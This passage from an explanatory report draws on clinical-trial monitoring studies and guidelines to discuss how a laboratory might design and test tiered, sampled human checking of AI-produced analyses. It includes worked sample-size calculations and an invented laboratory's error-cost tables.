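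Lighter checking can also create more work for other people. In six studies run from a hospital in Rennes, researchers compared full verification with verification of key values only. The lighter method took monitors 140 hours instead of 317 and left errors in 1.47% of all values and 0.78% of key ones. But data managers and site staff had 587 more queries to resolve. At an estimated half hour each, these took 294 hours, more than the 177 hours the monitors saved. A laboratory testing a lighter scheme should therefore count the time scientists spend investigating odd results as well as the reviewers' hours.

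Regulators endorsed lighter monitoring before most of these results appeared. *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of UK academic trials, traces the change to US and European publications from 2013. In 2016, the ICH amended its good clinical practice guideline, E6, to say that sponsors should develop a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach to monitoring". According to Efor's *Risk-Based Monitoring and the impact of ICH E6 (R3) on clinical trials*, the next version, E6(R3), took effect on 23 July 2025 and promotes a more proactive and centralised approach, in proportion to each trial's nature and complexity.

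### What carries over to AI-produced results

The trials support checking a sample of less important work and concentrating on the items that matter most, but not dropping checks altogether. Every trial in ADAMON and both groups of sites in START had at least basic central monitoring. Brosteanu and colleagues also excluded high-risk trials, where their lighter method would have been nearly as intensive as the full one. For a laboratory, the closest equivalent is to keep running the automated screen on every result and fully checking papers and major decisions.

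Errors at trial sites are also more independent of one another than errors by an AI agent. ADAMON's sites varied a good deal. If violations affected 60% of patients at a typical site, the study's model implies about 74% at a site one standard deviation worse and 44% at a site one standard deviation better. But carelessness at one site does not cause carelessness at another, so the good and bad sites largely balanced out across the 156 audited. A laboratory with a single agent could use lighter checks for a year without much loss, then lose thousands of hours in one month to a fault that affected many of the agent's results.

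Trial monitors can compare the data with a record, but many AI-run analyses have no known answer to check against. A reviewer has to derive one, and two competent reviewers may disagree. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024) does describe verification as a fallible manual process and notes that hospital records can be wrong. Even so, reviewers can usually agree more easily on whether a form matches a record than on whether an analysis supports its conclusion.

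A single error also tends to do less damage in trial data than in an analysis script. If staff mistype one patient's blood pressure in a trial of 1,000 people, the average hardly changes, and random mistakes in the two treatment groups tend to cancel out. Sheetz and colleagues cite a cancer trial in which full verification found mostly random copying errors and did not change the main conclusions. An error in an analysis script can reverse the conclusion by itself. The finding that lighter checks did little harm to trial results may therefore not hold for analyses.

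### Testing a laboratory's own scheme

A laboratory can test how well its scheme works by fully checking a random share of the results in every tier after the ordinary checks. Any errors these audits find are ones the scheme let through.

The laboratory has to consider how much harm those errors do as well as how many there are. The next table compares the invented laboratory's monthly plan with spot checks of 480 randomly chosen results, which would take about the same time. It uses the earlier figures, including a 10% error rate, and leaves out shared faults.

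| Scheme | Errors caught per month | Errors let through | Hours lost to those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered plan | 5.8 | 54.2 | 3,300 |
| Random spot checks | 14.4 | 45.6 | 9,200 |

The tiered plan lets more errors through, but together they cost only slightly more than a third as much as those under the other plan, because most are in exploratory work. If the laboratory compared only the number of errors, it would choose the wrong plan.

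A fair comparison of two schemes could follow ADAMON's design:

1. Before the test, the laboratory defines what counts as an error and decides how much worse the lighter scheme may be.
2. It randomly assigns whole projects or scripts, not single results, to the two schemes. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a bug under one scheme would also correct results under the other.
3. Reviewers check and correct the results as each scheme requires.
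4. Auditors fully check a random share of every class of results under both schemes, without knowing which scheme applied or what the first reviewer decided.
5. The laboratory compares the remaining errors in each class and multiplies them by the loss per error.

The number of audits depends on the difference that the laboratory wants to detect. If the two schemes leave errors in shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the results, each group needs about

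*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose 10% of results are wrong before checking. A check that catches 60% of the errors leaves 4% of the results wrong, and one that catches 80% leaves 2%. Detecting this difference requires about 1,140 results in each group. The next table shows how quickly that number grows as the difference shrinks, assuming each audit takes four hours.

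| Wrong after lighter checks | Wrong after fuller checks | Audits per group | Hours for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 3,400 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 | 9,100 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 | 42,400 |

Testing for a difference between error rates of 4% and 2% would take all of the invented laboratory's reviewer hours for more than three years. In practice, the test would need even more results. If auditors catch only 80% of the remaining errors, the observed rates fall to 3.2% and 1.6%, and each group needs about 1,430 results. If the audited results also come in batches of five from the same script, with slightly correlated errors (ρ = 0.1), each group needs another 40%, or about 2,000 results in total.

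A small test that finds no significant difference does not show that lighter checking is safe. To show that, the laboratory needs to set a margin for the largest acceptable increase in errors, as ADAMON did. If both schemes leave 4% of results wrong, the laboratory needs about 1,510 audits per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points or more. It should choose the margin with the likely error rate in mind, because ADAMON's margin became much looser when violations turned out to be common.

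One laboratory can still answer a narrower question without extra hours of checking, namely how often a full check finds an error that a spot check missed. Each month, the invented laboratory already follows the spot check with a full check for 14 randomly chosen results that guide experiments. By its own assumptions, the full check will find a missed error in about 5% of them (10% × (0.8 − 0.3)). After a year, it would have 168 pairs of checks and about eight missed errors, and could estimate the share at roughly 2% to 8%. At 200 hours per error, even 2% would mean losing about four hours for each result that gets only a spot check, slightly more than the 3.5 hours that an upgrade to a full check takes.

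To compare whole schemes, laboratories would have to pool their records. Twenty laboratories that each audited ten results a month could complete the 2,280 audits needed to test an error rate of 4% against one of 2% in about a year. They would have to agree on what counts as an error and record the model version and script behind each result. Results from the same model can share mistakes, so the pool should include several models, and the laboratories should compare the two schemes separately for each model before combining the results.
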